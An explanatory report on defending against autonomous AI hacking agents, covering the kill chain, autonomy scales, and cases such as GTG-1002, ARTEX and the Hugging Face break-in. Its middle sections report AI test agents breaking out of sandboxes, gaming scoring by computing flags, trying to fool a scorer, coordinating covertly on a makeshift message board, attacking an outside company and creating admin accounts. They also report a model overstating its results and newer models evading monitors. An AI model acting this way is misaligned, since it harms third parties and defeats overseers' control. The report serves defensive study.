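# Defending against autonomous offensive cyber agents: controlling their spread, hardening targets, detecting them and disrupting them

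## What autonomous offensive cyber agents are, and the four layers of defence

An autonomous offensive cyber agent is an AI system that plans and carries out an intrusion into a computer network with little or no human direction. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, chooses each step. A second piece of software, the attack framework, connects the model to security tools. It describes the situation to the model, runs the step the model picks, and returns the result so the model can choose the next one. Because the model is separate from the framework, an attacker can replace it when a better one comes out. A system counts as an offensive cyber agent once it gets through several stages of an intrusion by choosing its own next steps, even if a person is watching over it.

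Criminals and state-sponsored groups already use such systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Some of the frameworks involved began as tools for authorised security testing.

AI developers, software makers, network owners, cloud and internet providers, police forces and governments can all help defend against autonomous offensive cyber agents. Their defences fall into four layers. Proliferation control slows the spread of offensive capability, hardening makes targets more difficult to break into, detection finds agents at work, and disruption takes away the accounts, computers and networks that agents run on.

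### One intrusion, seven stages

Take a fictional haulage firm, Northgate Freight, with two hundred staff and one overworked IT manager. An attacker wants its customer records.

In the first stage, reconnaissance, the attacker finds out which of the firm's computers can be reached from the internet, what software they run and who works there. The firm's attack surface is everything an attacker can reach and try to misuse. Northgate's includes a server where drivers log in to see their routes. The login software has a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider do something its designers never intended. The maker published a patch, an update that removes the flaw, three weeks ago, but the IT manager has not installed it yet.

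So the attacker obtains an exploit, a working way to use the flaw, and packages it with a small remote-control program (weaponisation). The attacker sends the package to the server (delivery), where the exploit makes the server run the attacker's code (exploitation). The remote-control program sets itself up to survive a restart (installation), then contacts a machine outside the firm for orders (command and control). The attacker can now go after the records, which is the last stage (actions on objectives). The attacker finds a password for the customer database in a forgotten script on the server, uses it to get into the database machine, copies the records and sends them out.

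The seven names come from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three analysts at the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. They took the idea from US military doctrine, which breaks an attack into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and calls the sequence a kill chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole. The three analysts applied this idea to defence. An intruder in a network has to complete every step, so the defender needs to block only one. At Northgate, the patch would have stopped the attack, and a firewall rule that kept the server from contacting unfamiliar machines might have stopped it too.

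For each stage they listed what a defender could do under six headings from the same military source: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. At the exploitation stage, for example, monitoring software on the machine can detect an exploit, a patch denies it, and a memory protection built into the operating system can disrupt it once it has started. At the last stage, a honeypot (a decoy system with no legitimate users) can deceive the intruder.

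Their worked example follows one group of intruders through three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders recognise the package and block its delivery. When they take it apart they find a zero-day exploit, one for an undisclosed flaw with no patch. In March the intruders get past the December defences with new packaging and a new delivery route, but they reuse the exploit, which the defenders now know. By June the defenders have detection and blocking in place at every stage from weaponisation to command and control. Intruders reuse tools and servers because replacing everything each time costs too much, and each reused piece leaves an indicator of compromise, a recognisable trace such as a file fingerprint or a network address. From this Hutchins and colleagues concluded that persistent intruders have "no inherent advantage over defenders", a conclusion that depends on reuse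 staying cheaper than replacement.

### Who or what chooses the next step

The break-in at Northgate could come about in four quite different ways.

A worm, which is a program that copies itself from machine to machine and follows fixed instructions, could carry out this attack. It gets into the login server if the server has the flaw that the worm's author had in mind and the IT manager hasn't installed the patch. It finds the password in the script only if the author programmed it to look for one.

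Or a person could do it with AI as an assistant. The attacker asks a chatbot to explain an error message or write a bit of code, but decides what to try and types the commands, so the intrusion continues only while the attacker is working.

In the third case, a person names Northgate as the target and approves a few consequential steps, and an agent does the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a real intrusion of this kind, disclosed in November 2025, in which AI did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in only at critical decision points.

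A fully autonomous agent would need only a goal, such as obtaining customer data from freight companies. It would then choose Northgate as a target on its own, arrange the computers it needed, and carry on for weeks without anyone checking in. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* draws its main distinction between systems that mostly assist an operator and systems that plan and execute an operation from start to finish. In practice, there are many degrees of autonomy between the two.

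For defenders, the most important contrast is between worms and agents. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a study of how to detect offensive agents, point out that worms and botnets (large groups of hijacked computers under one controller) follow the same steps on every machine they infect. One patch or one shared fingerprint can therefore stop all of them at once. An agent that finds Northgate's login server patched can look for another way in, such as a forgotten test site. If it can also vary its tools between victims with almost no effort, there is less of the reuse that the kill-chain argument depends on. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect the traces of such agents to be harder to establish and to go out of date sooner.

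That is still partly a forecast. Martin reported that the frameworks British officials see in use today are noisy and easy to spot, and that they exploit no new kinds of weakness. They add speed and thoroughness at a low price. The officials also warned that later frameworks may be designed more for stealth.

Researchers have tried to rate autonomy on numbered scales, often modelled on those for self-driving cars. The same number can mean different things on different scales, so a claim that an agent has reached "Level 3" means very little unless the reader knows which scale it refers to. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Level 3 of six is "semi-automated", meaning the system can execute complete attack sequences, but only in specific, well-defined scenarios. On a general scale set out in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a Level 3 agent is a collaborator that works with a human as an equal. In *A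 Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Level 3 systems largely operate without human approval.

Of the 47 offensive systems the survey found in the research literature, 39 reached its Level 3. Most of the 35 defensive systems stayed below that level, usually with a person approving their actions. A likely reason is that a defensive agent's mistake can take down the defender's own network, while an attacker has much less to lose from a mistake. These counts show how much freedom researchers gave the systems, not how well the systems work on real targets.

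Autonomous attack agents have been getting more reliable quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, attributed the limits of autonomous attacks to agents issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of what they had done and being unable to recover from simple errors. By April the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had seen two models complete a simulated 32-step intrusion with no human help, though on a small and weakly defended network.

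### The IAPS definition, and what such an agent depends on

In March 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, named the agents at the far end of this range. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Ee, Rosen and colleagues) defines HACCAs as agents that can, without human supervision, conduct multi-stage attacks on well-defended networks over weeks or longer and keep their own operations supplied and running.

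The capability threshold for a HACCA comes from a five-step scale by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, which ranks hacking operations by the people and money behind them. The lowest step is an amateur with $1,000 and a few days to spare, and the highest is a leading state that can put up to 1,000 people and $1 billion into a single operation. A HACCA has to match at least the middle step, roughly ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. The threshold is set there because this is where opportunistic break-ins give way to sustained campaigns and the results become strategically useful to governments. It is only approximate, and the summary in Just Security sets it noticeably higher, at "tens of" hackers and a budget of at least $1 million. Northgate's intruder would meet neither version, but an agent far below the HACCA threshold can still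 rob a haulage firm and be well worth defending against.

The definition is useful to defenders mainly because an agent must meet certain needs to sustain itself. Ee and colleagues identify five, and each gives someone else a chance to intervene.

- **Infrastructure.** The model has to run somewhere. The authors guess that the first HACCA would need tens to hundreds of top-end AI processors, plus a similar number of rented virtual machines. An agent that uses a model through its developer's own service can lose everything when the developer closes the account. Hiding the model inside a victim's network is awkward too, since the files of a large open model come to roughly 150–800 gigabytes, some 100,000 times the size of a large conventional piece of malware.
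- **Coordination.** Copies of the agent working together must exchange messages, and those messages cross networks that other people operate and can watch or cut.
- **Resources.** Computing power costs money. Cloud companies and payment firms can ask who is buying, a procedure known in banking as a know-your-customer check.
- **Avoiding shutdown.** To survive the loss of one machine or account the agent needs others in reserve, and a provider may come across any of them.
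- **Adaptation.** An agent that improves its model by further training needs specialised computing clusters, which are concentrated among a small number of large companies.

A human operator can take over some of these jobs, such as renting the servers in advance. That makes the agent's task easier but leaves a trail to the operator. The need for expensive hardware is becoming less of an obstacle. The authors note that, on past trends, a single gaming graphics card can run models that match the best ones from six to twelve months earlier.

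### The four layers

Ee and colleagues sort countermeasures into four groups, which they call Delay, Defend, Detect and Disrupt. They describe the four together as defence in depth, a military term for placing several defensive positions one behind another, so that an enemy who breaks through the first still has to fight for the next.

| Layer (IAPS name) | Aim | Who can act | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
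| Proliferation control (Delay) | Keep the strongest capabilities away from malicious users for longer | AI developers, governments | Guarding model weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run the model, against theft |
| Hardening (Defend) | Shrink the attack surface and strengthen what remains | Software makers, network owners, governments that fund weaker organisations | Using AI to find flaws and write patches before attackers find them |
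| Detection (Detect) | Notice agents early and learn how they operate | Network owners, security firms, AI developers, cloud providers, governments | Placing honeypots where an intruding agent will come across them |
| Disruption (Disrupt) | Raise the cost of an operation under way, or end it | AI developers, cloud and internet providers, payment firms, police and governments | Closing the accounts and suspending the rented computers behind an attack |

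Northgate's IT manager can act in only two of these layers, hardening and detection. He can install the patch, delete the script with the password in it, and plant a false password that raises an alarm when anyone uses it. He has to rely on others to control who gets access to powerful models and to shut down servers that attackers rent in other countries.

The IAPS report uses the word "delay" deliberately. It considers permanently restricting the capability to a few trusted users, but rejects this as too hard to enforce and too burdensome for legitimate users. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, show why enforcement is hard. Once people have copies, the developer can neither monitor how they use them nor take them back. Delay is useful only if software makers and network owners use the extra time.

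Layers of defence stop most single attempts but are less effective against repeated ones. Suppose an intruder has to pass four barriers, and each independently stops half of all attempts. Only one attempt in sixteen gets through. But an agent is cheap to run and can keep trying. If it makes sixteen separate attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. Real barriers are also seldom independent, since an organisation too stretched to install patches is usually too stretched to read its alarms. Against this kind of attacker, barriers work best when somebody notices the failed attempts and acts on them before the next one, as the defenders did between December and June in the Lockheed Martin example.

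Ee and colleagues aim to create enough friction and visibility for defenders to respond before severe harm occurs, but do not expect to make HACCA operations impossible. They acknowledge that many of their proposed measures are theoretical or untested, especially against systems as capable as the ones they describe. Patching and closing accounts, by contrast, have a long record against human attackers. They say it is an open research problem whether autonomous agents leave any distinctive trace that a detector could rely on. They call feeding a hostile agent inputs that make it malfunction a "speculative moonshot" and would leave it to the most advanced defenders.

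## Establishing what has to be defended against

A threat model is a judgement, preferably written down, about who might attack a system, what they could do and what they would want. Northgate's IT manager needs one to decide whether to spend his next free afternoon on patches or alarms, as does a government deciding whether to press AI developers or hospitals first.

The public evidence on offensive cyber agents is recent and lopsided. It consists of a few well-documented intrusions, some official warnings and a handful of laboratory tests. It leaves out attacks that nobody noticed and many in which nobody could tell that the attacker had used AI. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an unusual case in which the security company could prove AI use, because the attacker's development framework was still on a device that its staff could examine. AI assistance often leaves no trace in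 a victim's logs, so Sophos thinks the number of cases is probably higher than any security company can document.

Three intrusions have enough public detail to be useful here.

### GTG-1002: espionage through a commercial AI service

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including major technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic assessed that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by Irregular, a firm that runs simulated attacks for AI developers, describes this as the first publicly known state-backed campaign with a leading AI model as its main operator.

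The attackers used ordinary tools. They connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to open-source tools that security testers already use, and put their effort into the software that joined the two. People set the objectives and some rough limits. The model then looked for ways in, exploited weaknesses, moved from machine to machine and collected data. This is the intrusion mentioned earlier, in which Anthropic estimates AI did 80–90% of the work.

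The campaign still needed its human operators, even though they did only a small share of the work. Claude regularly overstated its results, reporting access it didn't have or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check whether credentials worked and whether findings were worth pursuing. Irregular counts this checking among the practical barriers to fully autonomous attacks.

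Neither Anthropic nor the victims had an obvious sign of an attack. Each request to Claude looked like part of a security test by the systems' owner, and the commands on the victims' networks looked like a busy engineer's. The pattern appeared only over time, as the requests covered more of a target and reached deeper into it. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts as it identified them, and alerted the authorities and the affected organisations. By then the attackers had succeeded against a small number of targets.

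Anthropic could end the GTG-1002 campaign because the attackers depended on its service. For the same reason, nearly everything the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic, including the attribution to China. Irregular warns that a more careful group could split its work across several AI companies' services, so that each company would see only part of it.

### ARTEX and the attack on the European Commission

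GTG-1002 had to build its own attack framework, but by the summer of 2026 anyone could download one. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published one such framework, ARTEX, on the code-sharing site GitHub in July, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a warning dated 13 November. The developer said it was for authorised security testing, but attackers were using it by August.

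An ARTEX user describes a goal in plain language, and specialised agents turn it into commands and run them with little further human input. The framework works with models from many companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Chinese models were the most common on the attacker-controlled copies that investigators analysed, especially the DeepSeek Flash family, which is cheap and capable and showed no visible safeguards against this kind of work.

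The best-known attack linked to ARTEX hit the European Commission, which detected the first signs on 22 October 2026. According to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026), the attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems for more than ten days, including payroll, medical reimbursements and leave requests. The Commission took several services offline as a protective measure, which may have caused part of that disruption. Investigators found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. The case was still open when the Commission confirmed the attack on 19 November.

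The Commission's spokesman called the incident an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but named neither the tool nor a motive. The link to ARTEX comes from POLITICO, which reported that CERT-EU, the computer emergency team for EU institutions, had identified the framework. Nobody has said publicly who was behind the attack or how much the agents did unaided. The incident is good evidence that such attacks can disrupt a large public body, but it tells us little about how autonomously the agents worked.

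The FBI warning is more helpful on that question because it draws on many intrusions. Some went from initial targeting to administrator access in under three hours. People with little technical skill could run several intrusions at once. The traffic was noisy and could set off alarms, but defenders had little time to respond. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a short news summary, notes that people still picked the targets and supervised the runs in the attacks described in a second FBI notice. That places ARTEX attacks closer to the supervised agent at Northgate than to the fully autonomous one.

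Attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Others compromised customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a backup service. According to one version of the FBI text, this compromise enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream customer systems. According to the copy in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), from 19 November, the attackers *attempted to sign in* to that many. Defenders should plan on the weaker claim of attempted sign-ins.

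The FBI reported that security software on victims' computers blocked attempts to reach domain controllers, the machines that manage accounts across a Windows network. In other activity, the attackers listed the machines that lacked such software. An agent can keep searching for unprotected machines, so protecting most of a network may do less good than it seems.

People kept using ARTEX after its developer withdrew it. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the developer said in a statement on 8 October that malicious actors had abused the tool, and denied responsibility for their crimes. The developer also took the code down, but by then other people had copies and modified versions, and a commercial edition existed. ThreatRoundup relays a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet between June and late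 November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so this is not a count of attackers.

On 5 December the FBI widened its warning in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). The US government currently uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The FBI described ARTEX as one example of a broader shift and added law enforcement to the list of targets.

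### The break-in at Hugging Face

Nobody ordered the third attack. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company did not know whose system it was. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack.

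The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to exploit the flaw and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to have no uncontrolled route to the internet. It switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them all access to the same internal package store, called Artifactory.

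Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be exploited. The fullest account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, an independent AI evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. It found that agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, noticed one another's activity in Artifactory and turned Artifactory into a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

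Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring system would also read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on fooling the scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the calculated flags would have passed.

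The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. On 11 July agents uploaded datasets designed to make Hugging Face's servers first disclose secrets and then run commands. They went from running code on a single machine to having administrative control across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. According to OpenAI, by the end they had run code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also taken production credentials and some private data. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets its users download.

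Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, in which a language model sorts security signals from everyday noise. Its staff closed the flaws in the dataset-processing system, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models had refused the job because the evidence looked like an attack, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

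It is hard to say whether these measures alone would have stopped the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Activity on the message board had dropped sharply by the end of the next day. The attack may already have been subsiding while Hugging Face was removing the intruder.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI had several earlier chances to step in. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over Artifactory with administrator powers. The responders took the installation offline and fixed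 the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. A day later agents had built a new message board out of folder names.

On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alarm about separate agent activity inside OpenAI's systems led to an investigation, and on 20 July the two companies matched the stolen credentials. OpenAI then stopped the ExploitGym tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible, a prototype trained for persistence and working with other agents.

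This case is far better documented than the other two, but the record has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and read some 1,300 very long transcripts with heavy use of AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the account of the missed warnings is OpenAI's own, though a company has little reason to invent evidence against itself.

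On 16 July, Hugging Face guessed that the attacker must have used either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both possibilities assumed that a malicious person was behind the attack, an assumption that matters to anyone building a threat model. OpenAI was not the only developer to have such trouble. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

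### What ordinary organisations are seeing

Large cases attract investigators, but the best public source on everyone else's experience is the NCSC, which hears from organisations in many sectors. Its assessment changed over the autumn of 2026. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

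These statements are compatible. AI-assisted attacks can increase without an increase in attacks overall, since some of the rise may come from existing criminals changing tools. Victims' reports also take time to reach an agency. Still, the warning is based on a few months of incidents, and the size of the increase is unclear.

According to the agency, agents in these incidents tried one internet-facing service after another in quick succession. Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later work by agents or people. Martin reported that the weaknesses were all familiar and that standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. But attackers can now find mistakes much sooner, so a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years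 can turn up in minutes.

OpenAI's agents did find new flaws, several of them in Artifactory alone, but the Hugging Face attack came mainly from an unreleased model at one of the world's leading developers. Criminals running a free framework on a cheap model can rely on old weaknesses because there are plenty of them. Cheaper models tend to catch up with the leading ones, however, so planning only for old weaknesses may not remain enough.

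### What the range tests add

Few attackers have the newest models, so real incidents provide little evidence of what those models could do. The UK AI Security Institute therefore tests them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for testing attackers or defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's 32-step intrusion.

On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted flaw, and both models did original security research to get through. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, had never compromised the network. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168. The NCSC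 responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risk, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

Three conditions limit what the December test can show about a real company.

The institute ran the models with their safeguards off. An ordinary OpenAI customer would have to get past those safeguards and whatever monitoring OpenAI applies to accounts. The result is therefore a better guide to what a thief could do with the models' weights, or to what the models might do inside a developer's own tests, than to what a customer could do.

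A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended, so the test is weaker evidence about breaking in from outside than about what happens once an intruder has a foothold.

The range also had no active defenders, so an agent could make as much noise as it liked and fail as often as it needed to without anyone isolating a machine or resetting a password during the attack. A success in these conditions means that the hardening alone was not enough. It does not show how often the same agent would succeed against a competent security team, and multiplying the success rate by a guess about defenders would only hide the fact that this was not measured.

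The real cases provide a little evidence about active defence. Security software stopped some ARTEX users from reaching domain controllers. Hugging Face had working detection, but agents still gained administrative control of several server groups over a weekend. Afterwards the company changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. Active defence can evidently help, but only if the response comes within hours.

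### How this compares with the IAPS forecast

Ee and colleagues forecast that the first HACCAs, the highly autonomous agents they define, would appear between 2028 and 2030. They published in March 2026, a month before any model had finished even the institute's small network, so they had to project their dates from weaker models than those now available. Each part of their definition is worth checking against what has happened since.

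Technical skill has advanced fastest. The HACCA threshold is based on a budget of up to $1 million, and the December models cost $168 a run, which suggests that neither skill nor money will be the main limit on agents. The comparison is loose, because the test supplied a target and a working environment that a real attacker would have to find and pay for. The definition also requires success against *well-defended* networks, and the test network only partly meets that requirement because nobody was monitoring it.

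Some evidence also suggests that agents can operate without human supervision. OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face as a target themselves, divided up the work and kept going for days. They rebuilt their message board after OpenAI shut down an earlier one. This falls a little short of a campaign lasting weeks.

There is much less evidence that an agent can keep itself supplied with money and computing power. OpenAI paid for every processor its agents ran on and could turn them off, as it did once it understood what was happening. No agent in the three cases had to earn money, rent its own servers or keep a model running after its owner wanted it stopped. The range results do not show how easy or hard agents would find these tasks.

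The early end of the forecast therefore looks conservative for hacking skill and remains untested for self-supply. The exact date matters little to most defenders, because the agents that hit South Korean financial institutions were well below the threshold and had a person to handle whatever the software couldn't.

### Four ways an agent reaches its target

Northgate can now begin its threat model with its most likely attacker, a person using a framework such as ARTEX and a cheap model to try known weaknesses on many firms at once. The FBI says ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems, and the drivers' login server is one. An attacker may also use Northgate to get into another company's network, since agents can map the connections between suppliers and their customers. A haulage firm with a login to a supermarket's ordering system is worth more to an attacker than its own records would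 suggest.

Governments and AI companies also need to ask where the agent gets its model and who can take it away. The cases point to four ways the agent can get one.

GTG-1002 used a provider's service directly. The NCSC found that some attackers rely on illegal resellers, and Sophos reports attackers targeting databases that held other people's keys to AI services. An attacker can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, as Hugging Face did for its defence. The agents at OpenAI had a legitimate operator but went beyond what it had asked of them. ARTEX users can plug in whichever model they can get, so it can work with direct access, resold or stolen access, or a model the attacker runs.

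| Route | Proliferation control | Hardening | Detection | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A provider's service | The provider can check who its customers are and limit its strongest models to some of them | Targets can patch flaws and restrict access | The provider sees the requests, and the target sees activity on its network | The provider can close the accounts |
| Resold or stolen access | Weak, because the provider has checked a different person | AI customers can also protect their access keys | The provider sees the requests but may link them to the wrong customer | The provider can cancel a key, though the attacker may buy another |
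| A self-hosted open-weight model | Possible only before the developer releases the weights | Targets can act as usual, and much of the burden falls on them | No AI provider sees the requests, so targets, cloud companies and network operators have to notice | Cloud companies, network operators and police can act against rented or hijacked machines, but nobody can withdraw the model |
| An agent exceeding its operator's instructions | Customer checks do not help, but a developer can restrict which models run with safeguards off | The operator can strengthen the sandbox, and outsiders can remove exposed credentials | The operator can read the agent's actions and reasoning, and the target sees the intrusion | The operator can stop the agent as soon as it recognises the problem |

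## Deciding who may use the most capable models

A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can choose who uses it and what each customer may do with it. The choice is difficult because most hacking skills are useful for both attack and defense. A model that can find the flaw in Northgate's login software could help the software's maker repair it or help a thief break in. Removing that skill from the model would also prevent the maker from using it to find flaws.

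Vetted access is meant to avoid that loss. The developer gives its stronger cyber capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. IAPS calls this differential access, and its *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) sets out the steps a developer would take, starting with measuring what the model can do.

### Rating the model

IAPS suggests rating models on a scale from the UK AI Security Institute that runs from 0 (no cybersecurity skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The developer should use the highest level the model reaches in any area, so a model at level 2 in one area and level 5 in another should be treated as level 5. The developer also has to allow for what other people will build around the model. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built better software around models, which enabled the models to carry out complex attack sequences they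 had previously failed to complete.

OpenAI sets its own thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. The highest for hacking is "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A model also reaches it if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical.

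The strongest evidence for the rating comes from tests by OpenAI's own experts, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). They gave Astra a target's source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents, but none of their own ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, though on a build that lacked some of the usual defences, and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

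Benchmark scores are weaker evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws, but on one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one from memory.

Irregular, an outside tester, got mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two teams chose different targets, so their findings don't contradict each other. Still, the "Critical" rating in September was OpenAI's judgement of its own model. The UK institute's range test in December made that judgement easier to accept.

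### What the Critical rating required

The framework calls for stronger safeguards at this level, both during development and before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says these safeguards have to cover both malicious people using the model and the model doing damage that nobody asked for, as happened at Hugging Face. Customer checks don't address the second danger, so much of the work on safeguards took place inside the company.

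OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, while it isolated its training systems better and extended its monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. It encrypted saved copies of Astra and restricted access to them. Whenever Astra used a tool inside the company, a monitoring system watched for unauthorised behaviour and could page someone with the power to stop the work. Before staff could use any Astra-based model, it had to pass tests of whether it stayed within its instructions.

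For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and to be stricter with accounts that looked risky. It also added a monitor that stops tasks when the model seems to be exceeding its authority. To test whether models would exceed their authority, OpenAI gave them the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting shortcuts around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra did so in none.

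That is a large difference, but OpenAI later cautioned in the system card that a lack of failures in tests does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere, partly because models sometimes recognise a test. The card also reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's, and that Astra can sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when told to try. The monitors are therefore a less dependable safeguard than they were for the weaker model.

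OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient and released Astra two days after announcing the rating. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work. The Critical rating delayed the model by some weeks but didn't prevent its public release. OpenAI set the threshold, ran the decisive tests and decided when the safeguards were sufficient.

### Matching functions to users

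Once a developer knows what a model can do, it has to judge who would gain from each capability. IAPS pairs offensive capabilities with defensive ones and finds that they overlap a great deal. For example, automated penetration testing, in which software attacks a network to find its weaknesses, helps the network's owner fix them but can also show an attacker how to get in. The developer therefore has to consider who would receive each capability. A model that finds unknown flaws is more useful to a software maker, whose fixes reach every customer, than to a power company's incident team.

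IAPS describes three broad approaches, which become more restrictive as the risk rises.

The **promote access** approach suits low-risk functions such as spotting a badly configured server. The developer opens these to everyone or encourages their use by offering subsidies and early access to firms that protect essential services.

The **manage access** approach suits tasks such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates a flaw is real. Criminals need such exploits to break in, but so do security researchers who have to convince a software maker that a flaw exists. IAPS would let a vetted researcher produce the exploit but not a detailed plan for attacking a named target. Only the most trusted defenders, such as the makers of major operating systems, would get the model with minimal safeguards.

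**Deny by default** applies to capabilities that would make a small criminal group as capable as a state. IAPS's example is a service that simulates a state's attack on a client's network. The model's owner runs the attack with the client's permission and gives the client the findings, but not the model.

Even at the strictest level, IAPS wants some defenders to benefit. Otherwise there is an "offensive overhang": states and leading laboratories have the capability, but everyone else's defences have never been tested against it. If someone steals one of those models, defenders are worse prepared than they would have been under a less restrictive policy.

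### How Anthropic and OpenAI check their users

Anthropic began with tight restrictions on access. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had warned, in a draft post made public by accident, that models like this one would soon exploit flaws much faster than defenders could cope with. Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Its launch partners included 12 major technology firms, according to IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. Cyber Security News later put the membership at about 200 organisations, including US government agencies.

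Access has widened considerably since then. In June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which belongs to the same class of model but blocks the riskier cyber work. Since October Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered Mythos models in three tiers, each with safeguards relaxed to a different degree. A freelance researcher with a paid account can now apply to do defensive work with the kind of model that Anthropic limited to a small group in April.

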